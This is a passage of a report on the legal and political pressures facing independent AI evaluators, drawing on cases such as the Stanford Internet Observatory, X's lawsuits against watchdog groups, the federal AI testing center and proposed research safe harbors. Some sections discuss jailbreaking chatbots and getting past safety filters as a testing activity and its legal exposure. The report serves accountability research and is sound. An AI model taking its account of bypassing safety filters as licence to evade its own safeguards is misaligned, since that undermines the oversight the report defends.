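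Evaluators inside AI companies are in a worse position to publish than platform researchers were. A researcher with Twitter data or CrowdTangle could post a finding without showing it to the company, and a second team could often collect the same posts and check the finding. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI has to let the company check for confidential material before publishing, and other researchers can't repeat the work. The evaluator's independence is therefore closer to that of the 2020 election team, except that some of the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusions may never become public.

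Embedded evaluators also have less to fall back on than the New York University researchers, whose volunteers could still send in ads. Volunteers can't supply a record of how OpenAI trained an unreleased model or what its agents did on its internal network. The evaluators could go back to testing the public product, but they would miss many of the problems they were embedded to find.

A few additional terms would reduce the damage if a company withdraws access. An agreement could run for a fixed period that the company can't shorten without giving a public reason, and let evaluators finish and publish work they have started. It could also let them keep notes and test results in a secure place, to guard against deletion demands like Twitter's. CrowdTangle's users had five months' notice and still lost the tool, so notice alone wouldn't be enough. Only an outside obligation, such as Europe's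 data access law or the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, can make a company continue providing access when it would rather stop.

Another problem with OpenAI's short pilots is that they end on their own. Meta had to announce that it was closing CrowdTangle, and researchers could protest. A company unhappy with an evaluator's report can let the agreement expire and still praise the partnership. Transluce's six-week pilot will end around mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment but have not settled the details.

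## Government pressure on researchers and evaluators

Stanford University let staff contracts at its Internet Observatory run out without announcing that it was closing the group, and insisted that the work would continue. An AI company could let an evaluator's agreement expire in much the same way. By then the Observatory had spent more than a year answering a congressional committee and fighting lawsuits. Since 2025 the executive branch has targeted other platform researchers with canceled grants, a federal investigation and visa bans. The US government could use some of these measures against AI evaluators, and its own AI testing center has already lost some of its independence.

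### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the observatory in 2019 with a $5 million gift from the foundation of Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. Its small team studied influence operations, election rumors, false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, and the sexual abuse of children online. In 2023 it described networks of Instagram accounts that sold child sexual abuse material. It also found more than a thousand images of such abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

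In March 2023 Jim Jordan's House committee asked Stanford for its communications with the government and the platforms, and in April it issued a subpoena. The committee's staff later wrote that Stanford had handed over the election project's tickets only after a threat of contempt. The demands also covered undergraduates and graduate students. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the committee published students' names, which put them at risk of threats.

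Conservative groups sued the Stanford Internet Observatory and its researchers three times, by Platformer's count. The best-known case is *Hines v. Stamos*, filed in Louisiana in May 2023 by America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump. Its clients were Jill Hines, a health activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit, both also plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. They accused Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and others of conspiring with officials to suppress their posts. More than a year later, the court still hadn't decided whether the researchers had done anything wrong, but Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students.

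Stamos left as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract, another employee's contract expired, and the university told others on the eight-person team to look for jobs elsewhere. The Election Integrity Partnership now stated on its website that it would not work on the 2024 or later elections. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who had been the observatory's faculty sponsor, took over what remained of it.

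Jordan celebrated the news with a post that began "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory or that outside pressure had shut it down. It said the observatory's child-safety research, journal and annual conference would continue under new leadership, but acknowledged a funding problem because the founding grants would soon run out.

### How much of it was money

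The observatory did have a funding problem. Newmark's gift was five years old, and the observatory had struggled to raise more in a hostile political climate, as the Washington Post reported and Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* repeated. Most of a $3 million National Science Foundation grant in 2021 had gone to the University of Washington. Stanford's share was about $750,000 over five years, too little to pay eight people for long.

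But Stanford's choice of what to keep suggests that politics mattered more. It ended the election research, which had drawn the subpoenas and lawsuits, five months before a presidential election. It kept the child-safety research, which Congress had not attacked. Donors may also have found child safety easier to support, but the attacks on election research were probably part of the reason. (The journal's survival is weaker evidence, because it had its own grant from the Omidyar Network.)

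The legal costs were large for the observatory but not for Stanford, which had an endowment of more than $36 billion, so Jackson blames the university. His interviews suggested that cautious universities were declining to raise money that foundations were still willing to give. His sources included funders, who had a reason to describe themselves as steadfast, and DiResta sat on the board of the publication he was writing for. Still, his account is consistent with what Stanford dropped. Political pressure made the observatory expensive to defend and hard to fund, and Stanford decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

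### Why the University of Washington's center survived

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public was the other academic partner in the 2020 election project. It faced many of the same accusations and shared the federal grant, but it kept studying election rumors through the 2024 campaign.

The center's researchers faced pressure too. Kate Starbird, one of its founders, told the House committee that if she had children, "I would no longer be doing this work". Her students were also worried. Because the university is public, opponents could use the state's records law to request researchers' emails.

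Tenure probably helped, because professors had founded the Washington center and still led it, so the university could not end their work by letting a contract lapse. Stamos and DiResta had no tenure. Washington's researchers could also get legal help from the state attorney general's office, and a state university has constitutional immunity from many federal lawsuits. Two universities are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, or whether Washington simply had braver administrators.

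Most AI evaluators resemble neither university. METR has no tenured staff and would have to pay for its own lawyers. But it also has no parent institution that might sacrifice it to protect a hospital or an engineering school.

### The January 2025 censorship order

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It barred federal employees from using public money or their positions to suppress Americans' lawful speech, and directed the attorney general to investigate what the government had done during the previous four years. Its legal basis was the president's general authority over the executive branch.

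The First Amendment already prohibited officials from suppressing lawful speech, so the order added little to the law. It mainly gave agencies a reason to end work they associated with censorship. In April 2025, for example, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor to the Global Engagement Center. The order is also hard to challenge in court because it instructs federal employees and imposes no direct penalty on researchers. Researchers can usually sue only over what an agency does to carry it out.

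### Canceled grants

On April 18, 2025, the National Science Foundation cited the order in announcing that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. That day it ended about 400 grants, which the administration valued at $233 million. By the summer it had ended roughly 1,600, worth more than $1 billion. Misinformation research was only a small part of these cuts. Many of the other grants aimed to bring more women and minorities into science.

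Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the terms of the award allow it. Researchers replied that the foundation had ignored its duties under the law and, in some cases, had punished them for their views. The courts split, largely over which court should hear the dispute:

- In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the foundation and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. An appeals court left that order in force in August.
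- In a case about health research grants that same month, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that claims to get terminated grants back probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money disputes with the government.
- Judges in New York and Washington, D.C. declined to order the foundation to restore other grants while those cases continued. (The New York ruling came three weeks before the Supreme Court's, on similar reasoning.)

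A researcher who wins in the Court of Federal Claims can get money but usually can't get an order that keeps the project going. By the time the money arrives, the students and staff may have left.

Before the administration withdrew public money from this field, the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, had stopped supporting the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates websites for advertisers. Jackson notes that the grant was for work outside the United States, so even a project with no American subject could lose funding.

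### The FTC and Media Matters

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sent the watchdog group Media Matters a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The agency was investigating whether advertisers and watchdog groups had illegally coordinated boycotts of websites. The agency asked Media Matters for documents on its finances, its contacts with other watchdogs and its legal fight with Musk's company X. Media Matters had reported in 2023 that ads on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, and several large advertisers then stopped buying ads there.

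Media Matters sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found in August 2025 that it probably was, and blocked the FTC's demand while the case continued. She relied partly on hostile public comments by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and by people he had hired. In October an appeals court refused to suspend her order during the government's appeal.

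The result shows that a researcher can stop a federal agency in court, at least when officials carelessly reveal their motives. But it came late. Media Matters told the court it had already dropped some stories about the FTC and Musk. The New York Times reported in July that the group's legal costs from all its disputes had reached about $15 million and that it had considered closing.

### Visa bans

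Rubio announced in May 2025 that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who censored Americans. On December 23 the State Department applied the policy to five Europeans:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

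Only some of these people do research. Breton made policy, and HateAid runs campaigns and supports lawsuits. The State Department treated all of them as part of the same effort to make American platforms remove speech.

Immigration law lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy. If the reason is speech that would be lawful in the United States, the secretary must personally find a compelling foreign policy interest. Courts rarely question such a finding when the person is abroad. Since 1972 the Supreme Court has accepted a visa refusal if the government gives a reason that is legitimate on its face.

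People already living in the country have stronger rights. Ahmed, who is British, was a permanent resident with an American wife and child. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

The policy also affects people the State Department has never named. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that consular officers had instructions to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Anyone who hopes to work in the United States therefore has a reason to avoid those jobs, even if the government never bans another prominent researcher.

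### The government's own AI testers

The clearest case of government pressure in AI evaluation involves the government's own staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

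CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, one director lost the job within days of getting it. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The center has also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a June Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who ordered the halt. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

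Then the White House moved to take closer control. In October it planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News).

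The change in who supervises CAISSI is fairly well established, since a White House official and two former officials gave compatible accounts. The change's effect on the center's findings is unknown. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or soften results to please the industry, but nobody has shown that this has happened, and outsiders cannot check as long as CAISSI publishes nothing.

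A wish to protect American AI companies doesn't fully explain the halt, because the center had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and reported security weaknesses. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised this work in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and asked them to let the center publish again if possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Journal's headline linked the halt to national security concerns. Those concerns could justify withholding instructions for an attack, but they are a weaker reason to withhold every report.

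Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. It needs the money, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. METR alone announced new commitments in August worth about seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though donors may pay those over several years.

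CAISI's staff also have fewer legal protections than a private group. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so CAISI's staff could not use the argument that worked for Media Matters. The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy used to give them some protection, but on August 19, 2026, the department removed the policy's commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a senator's letter on the site of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department. In another letter, the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists NIST among the agencies whose work is at risk.

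### The secret testing framework

CAISI also has a role in a federal framework for reviewing AI models before release. The White House said it had completed the framework by August 1, 2026, and called it voluntary, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges executive power in court, requested the text on August 7 and sued on September 1. In the suit, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

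The group mainly objects that the executive branch now decides which companies can release their models, though no law authorizes this. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has retaliated before against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. It is too early to say that the government controls releases, because a company might be able to refuse a review with few consequences. But a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse, and without the text, outsiders can't tell what would happen if it did.

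The government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the quick response but thought the pages revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records:

1. the framework itself
2. the terms that AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related information clearinghouse
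3. documents identifying the framework's "trusted partners"
4. records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

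The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged or internal discussions. The third looks weakest if the document is the final text and AI companies have received it, because a finished policy that outsiders have seen is no longer an internal discussion. But the government needs only one valid exemption, and judges usually defer to agencies on classification.

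The secrecy makes it harder for private evaluators to check the government's work. If METR and CAISSI reached different conclusions about a model, the public could read METR's report but not CAISSI's report or the rules CAISSI was supposed to follow.

### The July letter on foreign money

On July 21, 2026, six Republican House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. Their letter (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026) cites Chinese and Russian state media that opposed new AI infrastructure and American export controls. It also cites foreign-connected funding of nonprofits that campaign on AI, energy and data centers. Much of its evidence comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin.

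The members asked whether any of these groups should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The 1938 law requires people to register if they try to influence American policy or opinion at the request or direction of a foreign government, party or other organization. Registered agents must disclose their contracts, payments and activities, and deliberate violations can be crimes.

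The letter is about advocacy. It doesn't mention METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator, and it doesn't require the Justice Department to act. Grouping it with the attacks on Stanford would exaggerate the danger to people who test models. September's campaign against effective altruism was more relevant to evaluators, since many evaluators share donors or friends with the movement, but it consisted of public criticism and imposed no legal penalty.

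By early December 2026, there was no public report of Congress or a federal agency subpoenaing an AI evaluator. A demand could have gone unnoticed, because some federal investigations stay confidential unless the recipient challenges the demand in court. METR and Apollo Research had appeared before the Senate as expert witnesses, whereas Stamos and Starbird answered questions from a committee that was investigating them.

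### Which tools could reach AI evaluators

How exposed an evaluator is depends on its money, its staff and its foreign contacts.

| Tool | What the government needs | AI evaluators most exposed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to its own staff | Control of the agency | CAISSI | Congress could write the center's independence into law |
| Ending grants | Federal funding | University labs | Other donors; METR relies mostly on private money |
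| FTC demand | A plausible competition or consumer issue | Groups whose reports lead customers to avoid a product | A First Amendment suit, if there is evidence of retaliation |
| Visa refusal or deportation | A foreign policy reason | Groups that recruit abroad | Strong for residents, weak for people outside the country |
| FARA | Political activity in the United States on behalf of a foreign organization | Groups with foreign government contracts | An exemption for purely scientific or academic work |
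| Congressional subpoena | A possible link to legislation | Any group in the United States | Very limited |

METR's contract to advise the European AI Office would not normally require it to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), because advising Europeans about European rules isn't an attempt to change American policy. But if METR campaigned in Washington for the same rules, it could be investigated, and answering the Justice Department's questions would be expensive even if METR had done nothing wrong.

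Visas are a bigger practical problem. AI evaluation is a small field that competes for staff worldwide, and Apollo Research, for example, began in London. The 2025 visa instructions targeted people who moderate speech rather than people who test AI models, but a consular officer might not recognize the difference if an applicant had tested whether a chatbot spreads election lies.

A congressional subpoena would be the hardest form of government pressure for an evaluator to resist. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and courts have long applied this protection to committee subpoenas. Media Matters could ask a judge to block the FTC, but Stanford had no equivalent way to stop Jordan's committee, so it had to negotiate, comply or risk contempt.

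METR also holds secrets that Stanford didn't have. Liam Byrne could only ask Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's October assessment, but a congressional committee could demand it from METR. Confidentiality agreements generally allow disclosures that the law requires, so METR's promises to Anthropic would probably not keep the documents from the committee. The committee might use the documents to check METR's conclusions, which would help the public, or it might search METR's emails for embarrassing remarks about Republicans.

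The risk of a subpoena could limit evaluators' access before anyone issues one. A company that expects Congress to obtain an evaluator's notes has a reason to show the evaluator less, or to let it read documents only on company computers. If evaluators kept their own copies, they would still have their evidence after a company ended the partnership, but a congressional committee could obtain those copies without going through the company.

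## Lawsuits and legal protection for good-faith research

Like Congress, a company that sues an evaluator can demand internal documents, staff names and emails. It can do so long before a court decides whether its claim has merit, and the evaluator has to pay lawyers in the meantime. The best-known suit against Stanford's researchers ended in dismissal about three years after it began (Masnick, 2026, *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*), long after Stanford had broken up the team.

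Elon Musk's company X sued two groups in 2023 after they published reports that worried its advertisers. One group won within eight months, but the other was still arguing in 2026 about which court should hear the case.

### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in early 2023 that ten accounts Twitter had reinstated could bring it up to $19 million a year in advertising. It collected their tweets by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically. X sued that July in federal court in San Francisco and made three kinds of claim:

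- **Breach of contract.** X's terms of service prohibited scraping.
- **Unauthorized access.** The center had used someone else's login to Brandwatch, a commercial tool that analyzes tweets under a license from X. X said this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.
- **Interference.** By getting the login, the center had supposedly caused Brandwatch to break its own contract with X.

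X said the center's reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. It didn't sue for defamation, so it didn't have to prove that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X had lost money because advertisers read the reports and left, and the scraping had cost it very little. Breyer held that a company can't use a contract claim to collect damages for someone's speech without meeting the stricter requirements of defamation law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute and other civil liberties groups had made a similar argument. The hacking claim failed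 because X hadn't shown the technical harm that the law covers, such as damage to a computer.

X appealed. At a hearing in the fall of 2026, one judge questioned how X calculated its contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No decision had been reported by early December.

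Breyer's reasoning would help most people who test AI models. If a company sues over a published jailbreak, its biggest loss will usually be embarrassment. But one trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and the appeals court could still narrow it. An AI company might also point to costs from the testing itself, such as the computing power needed to answer a million automated questions.

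The suit frightened other researchers before Breyer ruled on it. In the 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of its data.

### X against Media Matters

Media Matters' November 2023 article on ads beside pro-Nazi posts led to a much longer dispute. X Corp. (2023) accused the group of manufacturing the result. X said Media Matters used an account that followed only extremist users and big brands, then scrolled and refreshed until the brands' ads appeared beside extremist posts. For some of the advertisers, X said, no other user had seen such a pairing. It also said that 99% of its measured ads that year had appeared next to content that met an industry safety standard.

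A company could make the same complaint about almost any jailbreak. Testers work hard to produce an answer that ordinary users may never see, and the company can say that the headline made a rare failure look normal. Testers can partly defend themselves by reporting how hard they had to try, for example that 12 of 2,000 attempts succeeded.

X sued in Fort Worth, Texas, although it was then based in San Francisco and Media Matters in Washington, D.C. It claimed business disparagement and interference with its contracts and future business. After almost three years, the courts had mostly decided preliminary questions:

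- **August 2024:** Judge Reed O'Connor refuses to dismiss the suit, as reported by Hetzner (2024), in *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media*.
- **September 2024:** O'Connor orders Media Matters to identify its donors. An appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, suspends the order in October.
- **May 2025:** O'Connor refuses to move the case to California. After the Fifth Circuit tells him to reconsider, he refuses again in September (Koenig (2025), in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*).
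- **April 2026:** He orders Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information on how it edits articles (Brewer (2026), in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).
- **August 2026:** The Fifth Circuit replaces its 2025 opinion with a new one. In *In re Media Matters for America* (Graves, 2026), it again tells O'Connor to weigh eight factors, such as the cost of bringing witnesses to Texas, before he decides where the case belongs.

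The donor order followed X's request for the name and address of every Media Matters donor, however small the gift. The Fifth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024) quotes Musk's promise to pursue "anyone funding that organization". The judges found that X didn't need every donor's identity to make its case and that disclosure could expose donors to harassment. They also criticized Media Matters for ignoring an order to search for the documents and list those it wanted to withhold. The Knight First Amendment Institute wanted the court to recognize a First Amendment privilege for donor records, but the judges based their decision on the ordinary limits on what evidence a party can demand. An evaluator that promises its donors privacy therefore can't be sure it could keep that promise in a lawsuit.

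According to a case history in Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*, X argued that Musk was too busy to testify while it demanded the names of Media Matters' staff.

Media Matters sued X in California in March 2025, accusing the company of choosing distant courts to wear it down (Michigan Public, *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*, 2025). X had also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked the foreign suits, but an appeals court lifted the block that December because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025).

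The legal bills had effects that no later victory can undo. Media Matters partly blamed the suit for its 2024 layoffs, according to Common Dreams. Fox News (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that some staff wanted the group to declare bankruptcy. The $15 million in costs also included Media Matters' fight with the FTC, so X wasn't responsible for all of it. In spring 2026 the group's president, Angelo Carusone, asked employees who expected to leave within 12 to 18 months to tell him, so that he could limit the next round of cuts. *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) reported that the group made more layoffs soon afterward.

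In August 2024, X also sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry initiative whose safety standard X had cited against Media Matters. The initiative's parent organization shut it down within days, saying the accusations had drained its resources.

A defendant can sometimes recover its costs. The Wall Street Journal asked President Trump for $1 million after defeating his lawsuit, according to *Wall Street Journal seeks $1M from Trump after Epstein lawsuit defeat* (Stelter, 2026). An evaluator with 35 employees, unlike a newspaper with a large owner, might have to cancel a year's testing while it waited for that money.

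### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A group can also be drawn into someone else's lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its defense against a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder who objected to its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. NBC News identified them as Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Most campaigned on AI or corporate conduct, and several had criticized OpenAI's plan.

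The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes two of the demands. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. In it, OpenAI requested information about Encode's funders and contacts with Musk. Calvin said OpenAI also sought his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI law that Encode had helped draft. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

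OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding its critics. He said that using a sheriff's office was standard procedure. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them. Johnston thought OpenAI might be trying to overwhelm his group with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October.

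OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, because a hidden payment could have mattered in the case. It is much harder to see why the case required a small nonprofit's messages to legislators about a separate bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against OpenAI becoming a "frightening power".

Calvin said that Encode sent OpenAI written objections instead of documents, and that OpenAI never answered. In federal court, such an objection suspends the demand until the party that made it gets a judge to order compliance, so Encode's dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. Johnston said insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of the subpoena, which left the group uninsured against future lawsuits.

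None of this involved a model evaluator, but evaluators have records that AI companies would want in lawsuits against each other. METR, for example, knows things about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that their competitors don't. If two of them went to court over safety claims or trade secrets, each could try to subpoena METR's notes on the other. METR would then have to pay lawyers to protect a company's secrets in a lawsuit to which METR wasn't a party.

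### What the federal hacking law covers

AI testers have some legal protection, though it comes from several laws that Congress and the states wrote for other purposes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year from such access can also sue.

For years prosecutors and companies disagreed with researchers over whether breaking a website's terms of service "exceeds" authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court mostly sided with the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A Georgia police officer had used his own login to look up a license plate in exchange for money. His department prohibited that, but the Court ruled six to three that he hadn't violated the law, because he was allowed to use the database.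 Under the ruling, the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not those who misuse information they were allowed to get.

Under this reading, a tester who logs in with a valid account and asks a chatbot a forbidden question probably hasn't committed computer fraud. The Court left open whether a written rule can make part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

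Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between. A safety filter is a kind of technical barrier, but a tester who gets past it usually sees only what the model generates, not anyone's files. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated. A tester would face more legal risk if the jailbreak revealed another customer's conversations or gave control of the server.

Continuing to use a platform after a ban is also riskier than breaking a usage rule. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a startup had violated the hacking law because it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its computers. A researcher who loses an account and borrows a colleague's could face a similar claim.

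The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research adds some protection against criminal cases. It also states that a breach of terms of service generally isn't a federal crime. But the policy gives researchers no rights they could enforce in court, and a new attorney general could withdraw it. Nor does it bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. HackerOne asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI, and its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

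### The ban on bypassing digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If each prompt counted as a violation, a test that sends thousands of prompts could lead to millions of dollars in damages.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers bypass locks on generative AI systems to study bias, and supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The researchers who proposed the safe harbor submitted a comment in favor. Klyman and colleagues write that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also supported it.

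The Librarian of Congress declined to grant the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that most of the problems the researchers described came from companies' account suspensions, usage limits and terms of service rather than from Section 1201. A copyright exemption can't remove those barriers. The office also doubted that common methods such as jailbreaking prompts count as bypassing a digital lock.

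That made the refusal less damaging than it sounds. A researcher can cite the office's reasoning if a company sues over a jailbreak, though a court doesn't have to accept it. The reasoning is less useful to someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's weights or hidden instructions. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Breaking the terms of service

Contract law gives companies their simplest argument. A tester who accepts the terms of service and then does something they prohibit has breached the contract, whatever the reason. The company can close the account without going to court. To win damages, it usually has to show that the breach caused it a loss, and *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* suggests that losses from bad publicity shouldn't count.

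X has since made damages easier to claim. Its terms from November 2024 set them at $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond the first million. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment, but a graduate student may not want to test that in court. An AI company could write similar damages for automated questions into its terms.

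Terms can also decide where a dispute is heard. X's older terms sent disputes to San Francisco, so Media Matters tried to use them to move the case out of Texas, but O'Connor said it had given up that right. JD Journal's *Judge Rules Musk's X Can Proceed with Defamation Lawsuit Against Media Matters* describes the later version, which sends some disputes to the northern district of Texas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have named San Francisco courts. San Francisco would be better for a tester, at least until a company moves or rewrites its terms.

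Companies have also described evidence-gathering as hacking without suing over it. Longpre and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI tried to get part of the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Times had lawyers to answer the allegation, but an academic who read about it might have chosen a different project.

Evaluators who work under a signed agreement, such as METR at Anthropic or Apollo Research at OpenAI, face a different risk because they promise confidentiality. If they publish a secret they promised to keep, the company can argue that the disclosure itself caused the harm, even if everything they published was true. Breyer's reasoning about speech would help them much less, since they had agreed to stay silent.

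Federal trade secret law has one useful exception, which lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't let an evaluator publish the secret, and it may not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

### Laws against suits aimed at speech

Most states have an anti-SLAPP law, named after "strategic lawsuits against public participation", suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. California's works like this:

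1. The defendant asks the court to strike the claim, showing that it arises from speech on a public issue.
2. The company then has to show that it would probably win, before it gets most of the defendant's documents.
3. If it can't, the court dismisses the claim and makes the company pay the defendant's legal fees.

This would help a tester more than winning at trial, because the biggest costs come in the years before trial. Breyer used California's law to strike X's state-law claims, but it didn't apply to the federal hacking claim, which he had to dismiss separately.

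The United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply state ones. Texas has such a law, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court, so Media Matters couldn't use it against X's lawsuit in Fort Worth.

The difference between the courts explains much of why the two groups fared so differently, but X's claims also differed. X accused Media Matters of publishing a misleading article, but sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it got its data. A credible accusation of falsehood can survive an anti-SLAPP motion even in California. California's law would have helped Media Matters force X to show its evidence early, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a win.

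### What a safe harbor would promise

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to make two public commitments that would remove most of these risks. Under one, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the tests as authorized under the hacking law, give up claims for bypassing technical locks and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

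That doesn't stop a company from closing the researcher's account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would therefore also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize such research, to run an open appeals process and to restore accounts closed by mistake. It also couldn't restrict a study because the results might hurt its interests.

Researchers would have duties in return. They would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would usually wait 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw.

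The most important condition is that someone other than the company can review its decision about whether a study was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted this review because a company could otherwise call any embarrassing study bad faith, and its promise would do little to protect researchers.

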